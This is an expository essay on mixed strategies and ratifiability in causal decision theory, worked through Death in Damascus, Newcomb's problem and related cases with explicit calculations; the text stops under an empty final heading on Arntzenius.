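# Mixed strategies in causal decision theory: stability and exploitation

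## What goes wrong for causal decision theory when a choice has been predicted?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it doesn't know everything that affects the outcome. According to causal decision theory, one of its two main schools, the agent should choose the option with the highest causal expected utility, which is roughly the option whose effects it expects to be best. Philosophers have known since the theory's early days that it gives odd results when someone has already acted on a prediction of the agent's choice in such a way that, whichever option the agent settles on, another then looks better. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, defended what is now the standard repair, which is to let the agent choose by a coin toss or some other chance device. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy.

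### Death in Damascus

The best-known problem of this kind comes from a paper that Harper wrote with Allan Gibbard in 1978, one of the founding papers of causal decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man buys a camel that night and rides to Aleppo, and the next day Death knocks at his door there. Death explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces this version of the story to a 1933 play by Somerset Maugham, and versions set in other cities to the ninth century or earlier.

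Gibbard and Harper turned the story into a decision problem by supposing that the man knows how Death works. Weeks ago, Death used highly reliable predictions to choose which city to write in his appointment book for tomorrow. The man will die if he is in that city and live if he is in the other. Nothing he does tonight can change the entry, but his going to either city is strong evidence that the book lists that city.

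Let survival be worth 100 and death 0.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Leave for Aleppo | 100 | 0 |

The rows are the man's pure options, meaning those he takes without using a chance device. The columns are states. A state is a way things might be, outside the agent's influence, that settles what each option would lead to. "Death predicted correctly" and "Death predicted wrongly" are not states, because whether a prediction is correct depends partly on where the man goes. A calculation that treated them as states would rate the two cities equally whatever the man believed about the book, which would hide the problem without solving it.

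### The causal rule and the evidential rule

A credence is an agent's degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. To find the causal expected utility of an option, the agent takes the value of the option in each state, multiplies it by its present credence in that state, and adds up the results:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Here A is an option, K ranges over the states, P(K) is the agent's credence in K, and u(A, K) is the value of the outcome if the agent does A and K holds. The sum uses the same P(K) for every option because no option influences K.

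The rival school, evidential decision theory, values each option by the outcomes to expect given the news that the agent has chosen it. Its formula differs in one term:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

P(K | A) is the agent's credence in K on the supposition that it chooses A. The two rules usually agree, but they can disagree when an option is evidence of a state without causing it. Similarly, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

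Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows why many philosophers side with the causal rule. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that it would take both. The contents are already fixed, so taking both brings $1,000 more in either case, and the causal theorist takes both. For an equivalent problem with a predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time, Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* puts the evidential value of taking one box at $800,000 and that of taking both at $201,000, so the evidential theorist takes one. One-boxers do end up richer. Causal theorists answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports, that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer would have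 been richer still with both boxes. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39 per cent of 1,071 philosophers favoured two boxes and 31 per cent one. Among the 48 decision theorists in the sample, the figures were 73 and 21 per cent, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. The causal answer is also stable. With the 80 per cent predictor, an agent who supposes that it will take both boxes expects $201,000 from both and $200,000 from one. If it supposes that it will take one, the figures are $801,000 and $800,000. Taking both stays $1,000 ahead however confident the agent becomes about its own choice, so it has no reason to reconsider.

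### The loop

In Death in Damascus, neither option has such a fixed lead. If the man's credence that Death is in Damascus is p, staying is worth 100 × (1 − p) and leaving is worth 100 × p. The causal rule therefore favours whichever city he thinks Death is less likely to visit.

Suppose that Death's predictions are right nine times in ten. The man lives in Damascus and has always assumed that he would be there tomorrow, so he begins with a credence of about 0.9 that the book names Damascus. Staying is worth 10 and leaving 90, so he decides to leave. But because Death predicts such decisions well, this decision is evidence about the book, and the man's credence that it names Aleppo rises to 0.9. Now staying is worth 90 and leaving 10. If he changes his mind and decides to stay, leaving is again worth 90 and staying 10, and the cycle repeats for as long as he deliberates.

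The usual objection to stopping after the first step and acting on his original credence of 0.9 is that he would be ignoring evidence. Armendt argues that a rational choice should draw on all the relevant beliefs the agent has when choosing. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, add that the agent can collect this evidence without giving anything up. If he believes he maximises causal expected utility and sees that leaving has the higher expected utility, he has learned something about where he is likely to go, and therefore about where Death is.

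Decision theorists call this instability, meaning that deciding on an option gives the agent evidence that another is better. An ordinary predictor can cause it, and in the symmetrical story any reliability above one half is enough. If Death were right 60 times in 100, the man would compare 40 with 60 instead of 10 with 90, and the other option would still look better each time he made up his mind.

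### Why neither city is ratifiable

Richard Jeffrey, whose own decision theory was evidential, proposed a test that picks out the trouble. He was responding to cases like Newcomb's problem, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, sums up the idea informally: a ratifiable act is one that is "optimal if chosen". In the causal version, which is Harper's, an option is ratifiable if no alternative beats it in causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it. In symbols, the value of an option B on the supposition that the agent chooses A is

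U_A(B) = Σ P(K | A) × u(B, K)

and A is ratifiable when U_A(A) is at least as great as U_A(B) for every available B.

The formula uses two kinds of supposition. The agent first supposes that it has chosen A and updates its credences on that fact, as an evidential theorist would. It then holds those credences fixed and asks how well each option, including A, would do, without treating B as evidence of anything. The results for the man in Damascus are as follows.

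| Supposed choice | Value of staying | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 90 |
| Leave for Aleppo | 90 | 10 |

An option is ratifiable only if it gets the higher figure in its own row. Staying and leaving each get 10 against the other's 90, so neither pure option is ratifiable. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, is ratifiable. The same failure occurs in cases that don't involve fate, such as Andy Egan's much-discussed Psychopath Button (2007), in which a man would like to press a button that kills all psychopaths but is confident that only a psychopath would press it.

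Harper thinks any sound use of causal decision theory must apply the ratifiability test. Committing to an unratifiable option gives an agent evidence that the commitment was a mistake, and Harper would rather the theory recommend nothing than recommend such an option. The theory would therefore recommend nothing if the two cities were the only options.

### Changing advice and foreseen regret

Critics have two complaints about all this, which are easy to run together.

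One objection concerns the theory's advice. When the man asks what he should do, the answer is to leave, but once he resolves to leave, the answer is to stay. Gallow argues that a permission that lapses as soon as anyone uses it was never a real permission. If leaving is a rational choice, then a man who chooses to leave ought to be choosing rationally at the time. Armendt denies that anything has gone wrong. Causal expected utility depends on the agent's present credences, and the man's resolution changes his credences and therefore the ranking of his options, just as news of the book would. On Armendt's view, the critic wrongly holds the theory to an answer that was right for beliefs the man no longer has. This seems a good defence of each separate verdict, but it does not by itself settle where the man should spend the night. Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*,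 still describes the proper causal response to such cases as an open problem.

The complaint about regret is different. The man can see in advance that whichever city he picks, he will believe as he acts that the other would have been better for him. This problem comes from his situation as much as from any theory's way of handling it, because Death has arranged things so that his choice will probably turn out to be wrong.

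Advice can shift with the man's beliefs about himself without leading to foreseen regret. Suppose that a rescuer, not Death, waits in the predicted city, and that the man will live only if they meet. The causal answer still depends on what he expects to do. He should stay if he expects to stay, and leave if he expects to leave. But he will have no regrets in either city, because choosing a city is evidence that the rescuer is there. Gallow calls such decisions self-reinforcing and those like the original self-frustrating, and thinks the shifting advice is a fault in both. A slight change to the original story produces the opposite combination, steady advice with foreseen regret.

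### A bonus for staying

Harper considers a version in which the man has a reason to prefer Damascus whatever happens, such as wanting to see his mother, who lives there. Staying in Damascus therefore carries a bonus of 5.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 5 | 105 |
| Leave for Aleppo | 100 | 0 |

In the original problem, each city had an evidential value of 10, so the evidential theorist could choose either. The bonus breaks the tie. Given the news that he stays, the man expects 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 105 = 15. Given the news that he leaves, he expects 10. So he stays, and thinking further about his decision gives him no reason to revise it. *Death in Damascus*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, says that an evidential agent regards itself as doomed in both cities and picks the one where it will spend its last days more comfortably.

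For the causal theorist, the bonus changes only the figures. At credence 0.9 that Death is in Damascus, staying is worth 15 and leaving 90. Once the man has decided to leave, staying is worth 95 and leaving 10. The options tie at a credence of 0.525, where each is worth 52.5. Harper has the man's deliberation settle at one half in this version too, but the table does not support this. Staying would become ratifiable only if Death's reliability were 52.5 per cent or lower, which is hardly better than guessing. Soares and Levinstein get the same result from a cost of travel. They value the man's life at $1,000 and charge him $1 to flee, which is a tenth of a point on the present scale. The tie moves to 0.5005 and the loop continues.

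Reed Richter argued in the 1980s that cases like this show evidential decision theory to be clearly superior. It does give a stable answer, but an example in the essay *Back to ratificationism?* gives causal theorists some reason not to want that answer. An agent may open a black box or a white one. If the predictor foresaw black, she put $2 in the black box and $1,000,000 in the white. If she foresaw white, she put $1 in the white box and $1,000 in the black. The evidential theorist opens the black box, because $2 is more than $1. When he does, he is almost certain that the white box holds $1,000,000, and he is almost certainly right. Anyone who thinks it irrational to forgo $1,000 in Newcomb's problem should think this irrational too. The man who stays in Damascus to see his mother is in much the same position, since he thinks he would have a 90% chance of being safe in Aleppo.

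## How is a mixed strategy supposed to make the choice stable?

Since neither city passes the ratifiability test, Harper gives the man in Damascus more options. The man can decide where to go by tossing a coin, which may be weighted to make one city more likely than the other. Such a choice is a mixed act, in which the agent uses a chance device to pick among the pure options with fixed probabilities. Harper argues that one mixed act passes the test and that causal decision theory should recommend it.

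### Treating the predictor as a player

Game theorists had dealt with a similar problem long before. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Neither can safely settle on heads or tails, because an opponent who works out the choice can beat it. The standard solution is for both players to randomise. Harper rewrites Death in Damascus as a game of this kind, in which Death tries to be in the same city as the man.

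Each player in such a game moves independently of the other, so Death's possible moves can serve as the states in the man's calculation. This fits the story, because Death filled in his appointment book weeks ago. The moves remain independent even if an agent is certain how the other player's move will correspond to its own. Harper illustrates this with a different game, in which the agent's payoffs are as follows.

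| | Opponent picks his first option | Opponent picks his second option |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks its first option | 3 | 0 |
| Agent picks its second option | 10 | 2 |

The opponent's best reply to the agent's first option is his own first option, and his best reply to its second is his second. The agent is sure that he will make the best reply. The evidential theorist therefore expects 3 from the first option and 2 from the second, and picks the first. But the second option has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, and the agent's choice has no influence on his, so game theory and causal decision theory both favour the second. Harper concludes that game theorists already use the two kinds of supposition in the ratifiability test. They reason evidentially about what the opponent has probably done, then causally about how well each reply would do against it.

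Bringing in mixed acts takes one more formula. If the man stays with probability m and leaves otherwise, the value of his mixed act in a state K is the weighted average of the two pure options:

u(mixed act, K) = m × u(stay, K) + (1 − m) × u(leave, K)

The test is still whether any alternative beats an act A on the supposition that the agent chooses A. The alternatives now include mixed acts, but if no pure option beats A, no mixture does either, because a mixture's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of its pure options and can't be higher than the highest of them.

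Harper's full rule is to discard every act that fails the test and then choose the remaining act with the highest causal expected utility by the agent's present credences. He accepts that this is a radical change, since the rule excludes an unratifiable option even if it has the highest expected utility when the agent starts to deliberate.

### Fifty-fifty in Damascus

Harper assumes that Death can foresee which mixed act the man will choose but not how the coin will land. A predictor of this kind is a mixture-predictor. Everything that follows depends on this assumption.

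Suppose again that Death is right nine times in ten about the pure options. If the man supposes that he will stay in Damascus with probability m, he could naturally have a credence that Death is there equal to the weighted average, 0.9 × m + 0.1 × (1 − m). The values in each row below are based on that credence.

| Supposed probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Value of the supposed act |
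|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 58 | 48.4 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 58 | 42 | 48.4 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

An act is ratifiable if the last figure in its row is at least as high as the other two. A man who plans to stay with probability 0.6 thinks Death is slightly more likely to be in Damascus, so leaving outright looks better to him than his own mixture. The same is true for any probability of staying above one half, while for any probability below one half, staying outright looks better. Staying and leaving tie only at one half, so the 50:50 mixture is the only ratifiable act, and it is worth 50. The answer is the same for every reliability above one half, including perfect reliability.

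Harper adds that the mixture is worth 50 wherever Death goes. Whether Death is in Damascus or Aleppo, the coin gives the man an even chance of being in the other city. In a game against an opponent who wants him dead, no other act guarantees the man as much.

### Why a ratifiable mixture usually exists

This also works without the symmetry of the two cities. In any problem with two pure options, let m be the probability that the agent takes the first. If the first option is better when m is 1, it is ratifiable. If the second is better when m is 0, the second is ratifiable. Otherwise, the first option's lead over the second is positive when m is 0 and negative when m is 1, so as long as the lead changes without jumps, it must be zero at some value of m in between. The options tie at that value, and the corresponding mixture is ratifiable. In Damascus, the lead of staying falls from 80 to −80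 as the probability of staying rises from 0 to 1, and it crosses zero at one half.

With more options or more players the argument needs heavier mathematics, which game theorists already had. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, possibly mixed, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. His proof starts from an arbitrary set of mixed strategies and adjusts it. For each pure strategy, one works out how much its player would gain by switching to it while the others stay put, counting a loss as zero. One then adds each gain to the probability of that strategy, and scales the probabilities back so that they again total 1. (Skyrms has modelled deliberation with a rule of the same form.)

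This adjustment is continuous, so small changes in the starting strategies make only small changes in the result. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous adjustment of this sort leaves at least one starting point unchanged. At such a fixed point, each player is already making a best reply. Every mixture contains some pure strategy that does no better than the mixture's average and so has zero gain. If any other strategy had a positive gain, the rescaling would shrink the zero-gain strategy's share. At a fixed point that share stays the same, so no strategy has a positive gain.

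Nash's theorem is about players with aims of their own, and a predictor may have none. *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern 2018) proves a version for a single agent facing uncertain states, using a related fixed-point theorem by Shizuo Kakutani. The proof requires that a mixture produce the outcomes of its pure options with the stated probabilities and have no other effects. It also requires that randomising provide no evidence of its own, meaning that the agent's credences on choosing a mixture are the weighted average of its credences on choosing the pure options. The table for Damascus relied on this averaging, and Harper also mentioned it in passing as a proviso.

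Halpern gives an example in which the second condition fails. A predictor puts $1,000 in a red box if she foresees that the agent will open a blue one, and in the blue box if she foresees that it will open the red one. This much is Death in Damascus with money, and a 50:50 mixture is ratifiable. Now suppose that she also puts the $1,000 in the red box whenever she foresees any randomising. An agent who supposes that it will randomise should then open the red box outright. If it supposes that it will open the red box, it should open the blue one, and if it supposes that it will open the blue box, it should open the red one. No act is ratifiable, because the location of the money changes abruptly when the probability of opening red reaches 1. At a probability of 0.999 the money is in the red box, and at 1 it is in the blue box.

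The argument does not strictly need averaging. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study learning programs whose environment responds to their action probabilities. They prove that a ratifiable set of probabilities always exists if this response is continuous, and they expect it to be continuous in many realistic cases. Even someone with access to a program's code may be unable to work out its exact probabilities and will then have to estimate them from samples of its behaviour, which produces a smooth response. Halpern's predictor, who can tell a probability of 0.999 from certainty, would need much finer information than such samples provide.

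Skyrms lists two other things that can leave an agent without a ratifiable act. There may be a charge for randomising that makes some pure option preferable, or the predictor may foresee how the randomising will turn out. He warns against assuming that a ratifiable act exists.

### The bonus for staying, again

The version in which the man would like to see his mother shows that "Death foresees the mixture" can mean two things. With the bonus of 5 for staying, the two cities tie when the man's credence that Death is in Damascus is 0.525. Harper still recommends the 50:50 mixture, and says that it guarantees −47.5 on his scale, or 52.5 on the scale used here.

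A matching predictor copies the agent's probabilities. If the man stays with probability m, the chance that Death goes to Damascus is also m. Bell and colleagues model Death in this way. Death would also match the man's probabilities after watching a single trial run of an exact copy of him that tossed its own coin. Against a matching Death, 50:50 is not ratifiable. The man's credence that Death will be in Damascus would be 0.5, at which staying is worth 55, leaving 50 and the mixture 52.5, so he should stay. Staying and leaving are worth the same when he stays with probability 0.525, so that is the ratifiable mixture. If Death matches only with the nine-in-ten reliability used earlier, the ratifiable probability of staying is about 0.531.

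A best-responding predictor looks at the probabilities and goes wherever he is more likely to catch the man. Death is this kind of predictor in Harper's zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. He goes to Damascus for certain if m is above one half, goes to Aleppo for certain if m is below it, and is indifferent only at one half. The man's equilibrium strategy is therefore 50:50, and Harper's guarantee is correct, since the mixture yields 52.5 whichever city Death goes to. But for the equilibrium to hold, Death must go to Damascus with probability 0.525, because otherwise the man would have a reason to choose one city outright instead of randomizing.

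So Harper's one half is correct if the opponent best-responds, but not if the opponent matches. Weirich (1986) reports the same pattern in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* for a version of the story with different payoffs. If the predictor cares only about being right, the agent plays ½ and ½ while the predictor plays 5/9 and 4/9. The two kinds of predictor lead to the same mixture whenever escape is worth the same in both cities, as it is in the original story. In the bonus version, escape is worth 105 in Damascus and 100 in Aleppo.

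When the man mixes 50:50, the best-responding Death has no reason to prefer either city, so his aims don't explain why he would choose Damascus with probability 0.525. Suppose the man thinks that an indifferent Death would toss a fair coin. Staying is then worth 55 to him, more than his mixture, and since every other value of m gives Death a clear target, no act is ratifiable. Equilibrium theory gets the figure of 0.525 by assuming that both players are in equilibrium, but the man needs a reason to believe that about Death, and nothing in the story provides one. He doesn't need this belief against a matching Death, because his own probabilities determine Death's.

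### Richter's partner

Reed Richter thought that unstable cases favour evidential decision theory. He offered a problem with a partner instead of an enemy, in which each partner chooses between two options and both receive the same payoff.

| | Partner picks the first | Partner picks the second |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the first | 10 | 100 |
| Pick the second | 100 | −1,000 |

The agent expects its partner to choose as it does. Richter held that the agent should pick the first option, to avoid the loss of 1,000. This conflicts with causal decision theory, because an agent who is confident that both will pick the first option thinks it would get 100 instead of 10 by switching to the second.

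Harper extends the expectation to mixed acts, so that the partner is a matching predictor. If both pick the first option with probability q, the first is worth 10q + 100(1 − q) and the second 100q − 1,000(1 − q). These are equal when 1,190q = 1,100, so q is about 0.9244 and each option is worth about 16.8. This mixture is the only ratifiable choice, and it is worth more than the 10 that Richter's advice would bring. If the partners' chance devices are independent, both pick the second option, with its loss of 1,000, only about once in 175 times.

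This seems a good answer to Richter, and better than Harper claims. A probability of 0.9244 has the highest expected payoff of any that two matching partners could share, so an evidential theorist who was free to randomise would choose it too. The case for evidential decision theory here depended on leaving out mixed acts. The partners would do better if one picked the first option and the other the second, which would give them 100 each, but people who are sure of acting alike can't plan on that. Nash proved that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium, one in which players in the same position use the same strategy, so a matching pair in a game like this always has at least one ratifiable act.

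### The three shells

Skyrms devised a harder case for the ratifiability test. An agent may take whatever is under one of three shells, and a very good predictor has arranged the money as follows.

| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell 1 | $0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Take shell 2 | 0 | $10 | $200 |
| Take shell 3 | 0 | $100 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure option. An agent who expects to take shell 1 thinks the other shells are empty, but one who expects to take shell 2 would prefer shell 3, and vice versa. A rule that allowed only ratifiable pure options would therefore make the agent take shell 1 and its ten cents. But unless the agent is more than 99.86 per cent sure that the predictor foresaw shell 1, at least one of the other shells has a higher expected value by the agent's current credences.

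Mixed acts help here too. Suppose the agent will take shell 2 with probability q and shell 3 otherwise, and the predictor matches these probabilities. Shell 2 is then worth 10q + 200(1 − q) and shell 3 is worth 100q + 20(1 − q). Setting these equal gives 180(1 − q) = 90q, so q is 2/3. Shells 2 and 3 are then each worth about $73.33 and shell 1 is worth nothing, so this mixture is ratifiable. Shell 1 is also ratifiable, so the agent needs the last step of Harper's rule to choose between shell 1 and the mixture. If it begins with a credence of 1/3 in each prediction, the mixture is worth $60 and shell 1 about 3 cents. (A third ratifiable act takes shell 1 with a probability of about 0.9986, and is hardly better than shell 1.) Harper thinks the two-thirds mixture is also the intuitively rational choice.

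The kind of predictor makes more difference here than in Damascus. Weirich calculates that if the predictor cares only about being right, then in equilibrium the agent chooses evenly between shells 2 and 3, while the predictor foresees shell 2 with probability 2/3. If the agent instead stuck to choosing shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3, that predictor would foresee shell 2 for certain, and the agent's expected winnings would drop from $73.33 to $40.

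Ratifiability also does not pick out the mixture with the highest expected winnings. Against a matching predictor, an even split between shells 2 and 3 wins an average of $82.50. But an agent who supposes that it will split evenly values shell 2 at $105, so the split is not ratifiable. The evidential theorist and Harper agree about Richter's partner once mixed acts are available, but they disagree again here.

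Weirich objects more generally to the last step of Harper's rule. In Skyrms's Nice Demon example, a demon rewards an agent for choosing the option the demon predicted. The reward is 1 for the first option and 2 for the second. Both options are ratifiable. The rule has the agent choose between them by its present credences, so if it is more than two thirds sure that the demon predicted the first, it takes the first despite the smaller reward. Weirich thinks this is a mistake, because those credences are out of date once the agent has decided. He would rank ratifiable options by the reward the agent would expect if it chose each one, and so take the second. A causal theorist can reply that the demon has already made his prediction, so if he probably predicted the first option, the second will probably bring nothing.

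### When no act is ratifiable

Mixed acts are not always available, since the agent may have no chance device or may face a predictor like the one with the red and blue boxes. Harper calls cases without any ratifiable act "genuinely pathological" and is content for causal decision theory to give no advice in them.

Halpern doubts that all such cases deserve the label. He points out that randomising takes mental effort, so a problem in which it lowers the agent's utility isn't strange. Skyrms suggests that an agent who sees that no act is ratifiable may as well ignore ratifiability and take the option with the highest current expected utility, even if it foresees regret. Halpern also prefers following the causal rule and accepting the regret.

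Weirich objects that without mixed acts Harper's rule sometimes gives a bad recommendation rather than none. In the shell game, it recommends the ten cents. Weirich's own rule keeps an option if every chain of improvements that leads away from it can also lead back. Among the options kept, it selects the one the agent would be most glad to learn it had chosen. This rule recommends shell 3, for $20, and staying in Damascus for the man with the bonus. But comparing the remaining options by how glad the agent would be to learn of each choice is evidential, and it brings back an evidential problem. In the example of the black and white boxes, where each choice also makes the other look better, Weirich's rule would have the agent open the black box for $2 while believing that the white one holds $1,000,000.

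The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks a decision rule should cover as many cases as possible, and describes a case where a rule that gives no recommendation is hard to defend. Death predicts the man's choice of city correctly only 60 per cent of the time, but Death's sister is watching and will kill the man at once if he ends up unsure what he will do. Neither city is ratifiable, but going straight to either gives him a 40 per cent chance of living, while hesitating gives him none.

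## Is being undecided the same as choosing at random?

Being undecided is different from choosing a mixed act. An agent chooses a mixed act, and its probabilities belong to a chance device, such as a coin. Indecision requires no such device. It consists of the agent's credences about which option it will take, which the agent doesn't choose and which can be wrong, like any forecast. Some writers treat the two conditions as one, and the calculations of a man whose credence that he will stay in Damascus is 0.5 do look just like those of a man who has chosen the 50:50 mixture. But a man who has firmly resolved to toss a coin also has a credence of 0.5 that he will end up in Damascus, and he isn't undecided.

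### Deliberating in small steps

In Skyrms's models of deliberation, the man changes his mind gradually instead of going round the original loop in jumps. The man leans towards whichever option looks better at the moment, and he treats the leaning as evidence about what he will do, and so about what Death foresaw. Harper reports one of Skyrms's rules for the size of each step:

new P(A) = [k × P(A) + gain(A)] / [k + sum of all gains]

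P(A) is the agent's credence that it will take option A. The value of the agent's present indecision is the average of the options' causal expected utilities, weighted by its credences in taking them. The gain of A is the amount by which A's causal expected utility exceeds that value, or zero if it doesn't. The constant k measures caution, and a larger k means smaller steps.

Suppose for simplicity that Death never errs, so that the man's credence that Death is in Damascus always equals his credence that he will stay. Let k be 100, and let his initial credence that he will stay be 0.6. Staying is then worth 40 and leaving 60, and his indecision is worth 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 48. Only leaving has a gain over his indecision, of 12, so his new credence in staying is 60/112, or about 0.536. Each later step repeats the calculation with the updated credence.

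| Step | Credence in staying | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Value of indecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 48.0 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 46.4 | 53.6 | 49.7 |
| 2 | 0.516 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 49.9 |
| 3 | 0.508 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 50.0 |

Each step roughly halves the distance to 0.5. At 0.5 the options tie, so neither has a gain and the leaning stops changing. Such a resting point is a deliberational equilibrium. If Death is right only nine times in ten, the first two steps lead to 0.547 and 0.526, and the resting point is still 0.5.

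A less cautious man overshoots one half. With k at 40, his first step takes him to 0.462 and his second to 0.512. With k at 10, he goes from 0.6 to 0.273, then to 0.831, and eventually alternates forever between about 0.887 and 0.113. In this problem, he never settles if k is below 25, and if k is zero he repeats the original loop. Harper therefore goes too far in saying that the man gets stuck at one half under all of Skyrms's schemes, at least for the rule he quotes. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2008) uses Brouwer's theorem to show that a continuous updating rule always has a resting point, but this doesn't guarantee that a deliberator will reach it.

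Other rules reach equilibrium by different steps. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, gives one that multiplies the credence in each option by the option's value and divides by the value of indecision. If the credence in staying starts at 0.6, it becomes 0.6 × 40/48 = 0.5. Against a perfect Death, this rule reaches one half in a single step from any starting point short of certainty. Joyce thinks the details of the rule matter little, provided that it raises the agent's credence in options that beat the present state of indecision and doesn't rule any option out too early. Neither he nor Arntzenius thinks a rational agent must go through the steps. An ideally rational agent would start in equilibrium, and the steps are a way of finding that equilibrium.

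### Which leaning is the resting point?

In the symmetrical story the answer is one half. In other cases it depends on what the agent holds fixed as its leaning changes. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, shows this with Egan's Murder Lesion. An assassin is deciding whether to shoot a king. If she shoots and hits him, a golden age follows, worth 100. If she shoots and misses, he will have her tortured, worth 0. If she refrains, things stay as they are, worth 50. Thirty per cent of people have a brain lesion that leads 70 per cent of them to shoot but makes all who shoot miss. Of those without the lesion, 10 per cent shoot, and they always hit. A person who shoots therefore has a 75 per cent chance of having the lesion, and one who refrains has a 12.5 per cent chance.

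Shooting and refraining tie when the assassin's credence that she has the lesion is 0.5. If she holds fixed the probabilities of having the lesion given that she shoots or refrains (75 and 12.5 per cent), her credence that she will shoot is 0.6 at the tie. If she instead holds fixed the probabilities that people with and without the lesion shoot (70 and 10 per cent), it is 0.4. Joyce prefers the second method here, because the assassin has no reason to think herself an exception to the statistics, but he says he has no principled argument against the first. She therefore ends up leaning towards shooting on the first method and towards refraining on the second, even though her credence about the lesion is the same. Anyone who equates this leaning with a mixed act would have to say which of the two mixtures the theory recommends.

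Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, studies a form of deliberation in which leanings gradually stop being evidence. The idea builds on Ellery Eells's argument that whatever makes an act a sign of the state must work through the agent's beliefs and desires, so an agent who fully knows these learns nothing more about the state from its act. In a model by Simon Huttegger, an evidential agent gains this knowledge by deliberating. It leans increasingly towards the option with the higher evidential value, while its credences in the state given each option move closer together until they are equal. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential agent always ends up taking both boxes, as a causal agent would.

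Khan applies the model to a woman called Tereza, who must pay to flee from Damascus. Fleeing costs 10 on the present scale, so it is worth 90 if Death is in Damascus and −10 if he is in Aleppo. Let a be her credence that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and b her credence that he is there given that she flees. The evidential value of staying is 100a and that of fleeing is 90 − 100b, so she prefers to stay if a + b is above 0.9 and to flee if it is below.

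Khan thinks it plausible that a and b would converge to their average. In that case their sum never changes, so its starting value determines the outcome. If Death is 99 per cent reliable about both choices, a + b is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, and Tereza becomes certain that she will stay. If he foresees flight only 85 per cent of the time, the sum is 0.86, and she becomes certain that she will flee. She remains undecided only if the sum is exactly 0.9, and then she keeps her initial leaning.

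A causal deliberator facing the 99 per cent Death would settle at a credence of about 0.449 in fleeing. (Khan gives 0.474, which does not follow from her payoffs.) Khan concludes that the evidential agent would reach the causal agent's answer only by a very particular route, and that the agreement would look forced. Her analysis also shows that the man in Damascus keeps returning to one half because each of his leanings is evidence about Death. If they stopped being evidence, nothing would push him back towards any particular figure once the cities tied.

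Khan points out that the agents in Skyrms's and Huttegger's models have only pure options. When their deliberation ends at a probability between 0 and 1, they are undecided. The probability describes an act only if the agent also has a chance device it can set to that probability.

### Harper's internal chance device

Harper thinks the man has such a device inside him. At 0.5, he has "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". If he believed that he was tending towards Damascus with any other probability, he would reason his way back to one half, so Harper takes the man's actual tendency to be one half. If someone then forced him to choose, or if he chose on a whim, he would be carrying out the 50:50 mixture without a coin. Harper assumes that Death can't foresee how a coin will land, and he extends this assumption to the internal device.

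The argument shows that the man's opinion of his own tendency returns to one half, but not that the tendency itself does. If he remains undecided, something other than deliberation has to determine what he does, such as nerves, habit or the distance to the city gate. Suppose that whenever he is still undecided at dawn, he stays in bed. If he is unaware of this habit, his credence in staying can be 0.5 while the chance that he stays is close to 1. Death, who studied the man before predicting, may well know about the habit. If the man knows about it too, being undecided is strong evidence that he will stay, and 0.5 is no longer a resting point for his credence.

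Harper's picture is even harder to accept when the options aren't symmetrical. With the bonus of 5 for staying and a Death who is right nine times in ten, the internal device would have to choose Damascus with a probability of about 0.531, and it is hard to see why nerves or habit would produce that figure.

Schwarz (2017) makes the more modest claim in *Dicing with death* that the mechanism that breaks the tie will look random to the agent, with probabilities that match the agent's state of indecision. It could still be quite predictable to someone else. Death's ability to foresee the tie-break is also separate from his ability to foresee a coin toss, since a predictor might be good at predicting brains and bad at predicting coins, or the reverse.

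The man's indecision is worth 50 if Death can't foresee the tie-break, as Harper says, but 0 if Death can foresee it perfectly, because an undecided man is then certain to die. In the second case, the man still gives each city an even chance of being safe, so going straight to either is worth 50. Schwarz holds that a state of indecision is an equilibrium only if no pure option is worth more, so this one is not an equilibrium. No other leaning is an equilibrium either, and neither city is stable as an outright decision. The problem doesn't appear under Skyrms's rule because that rule always values indecision as an average of the options. Schwarz finds the result awkward, and suggests that decision theory either gives no answer here or needs a further rule for choosing among states that aren't in equilibrium.

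### Arntzenius on regret

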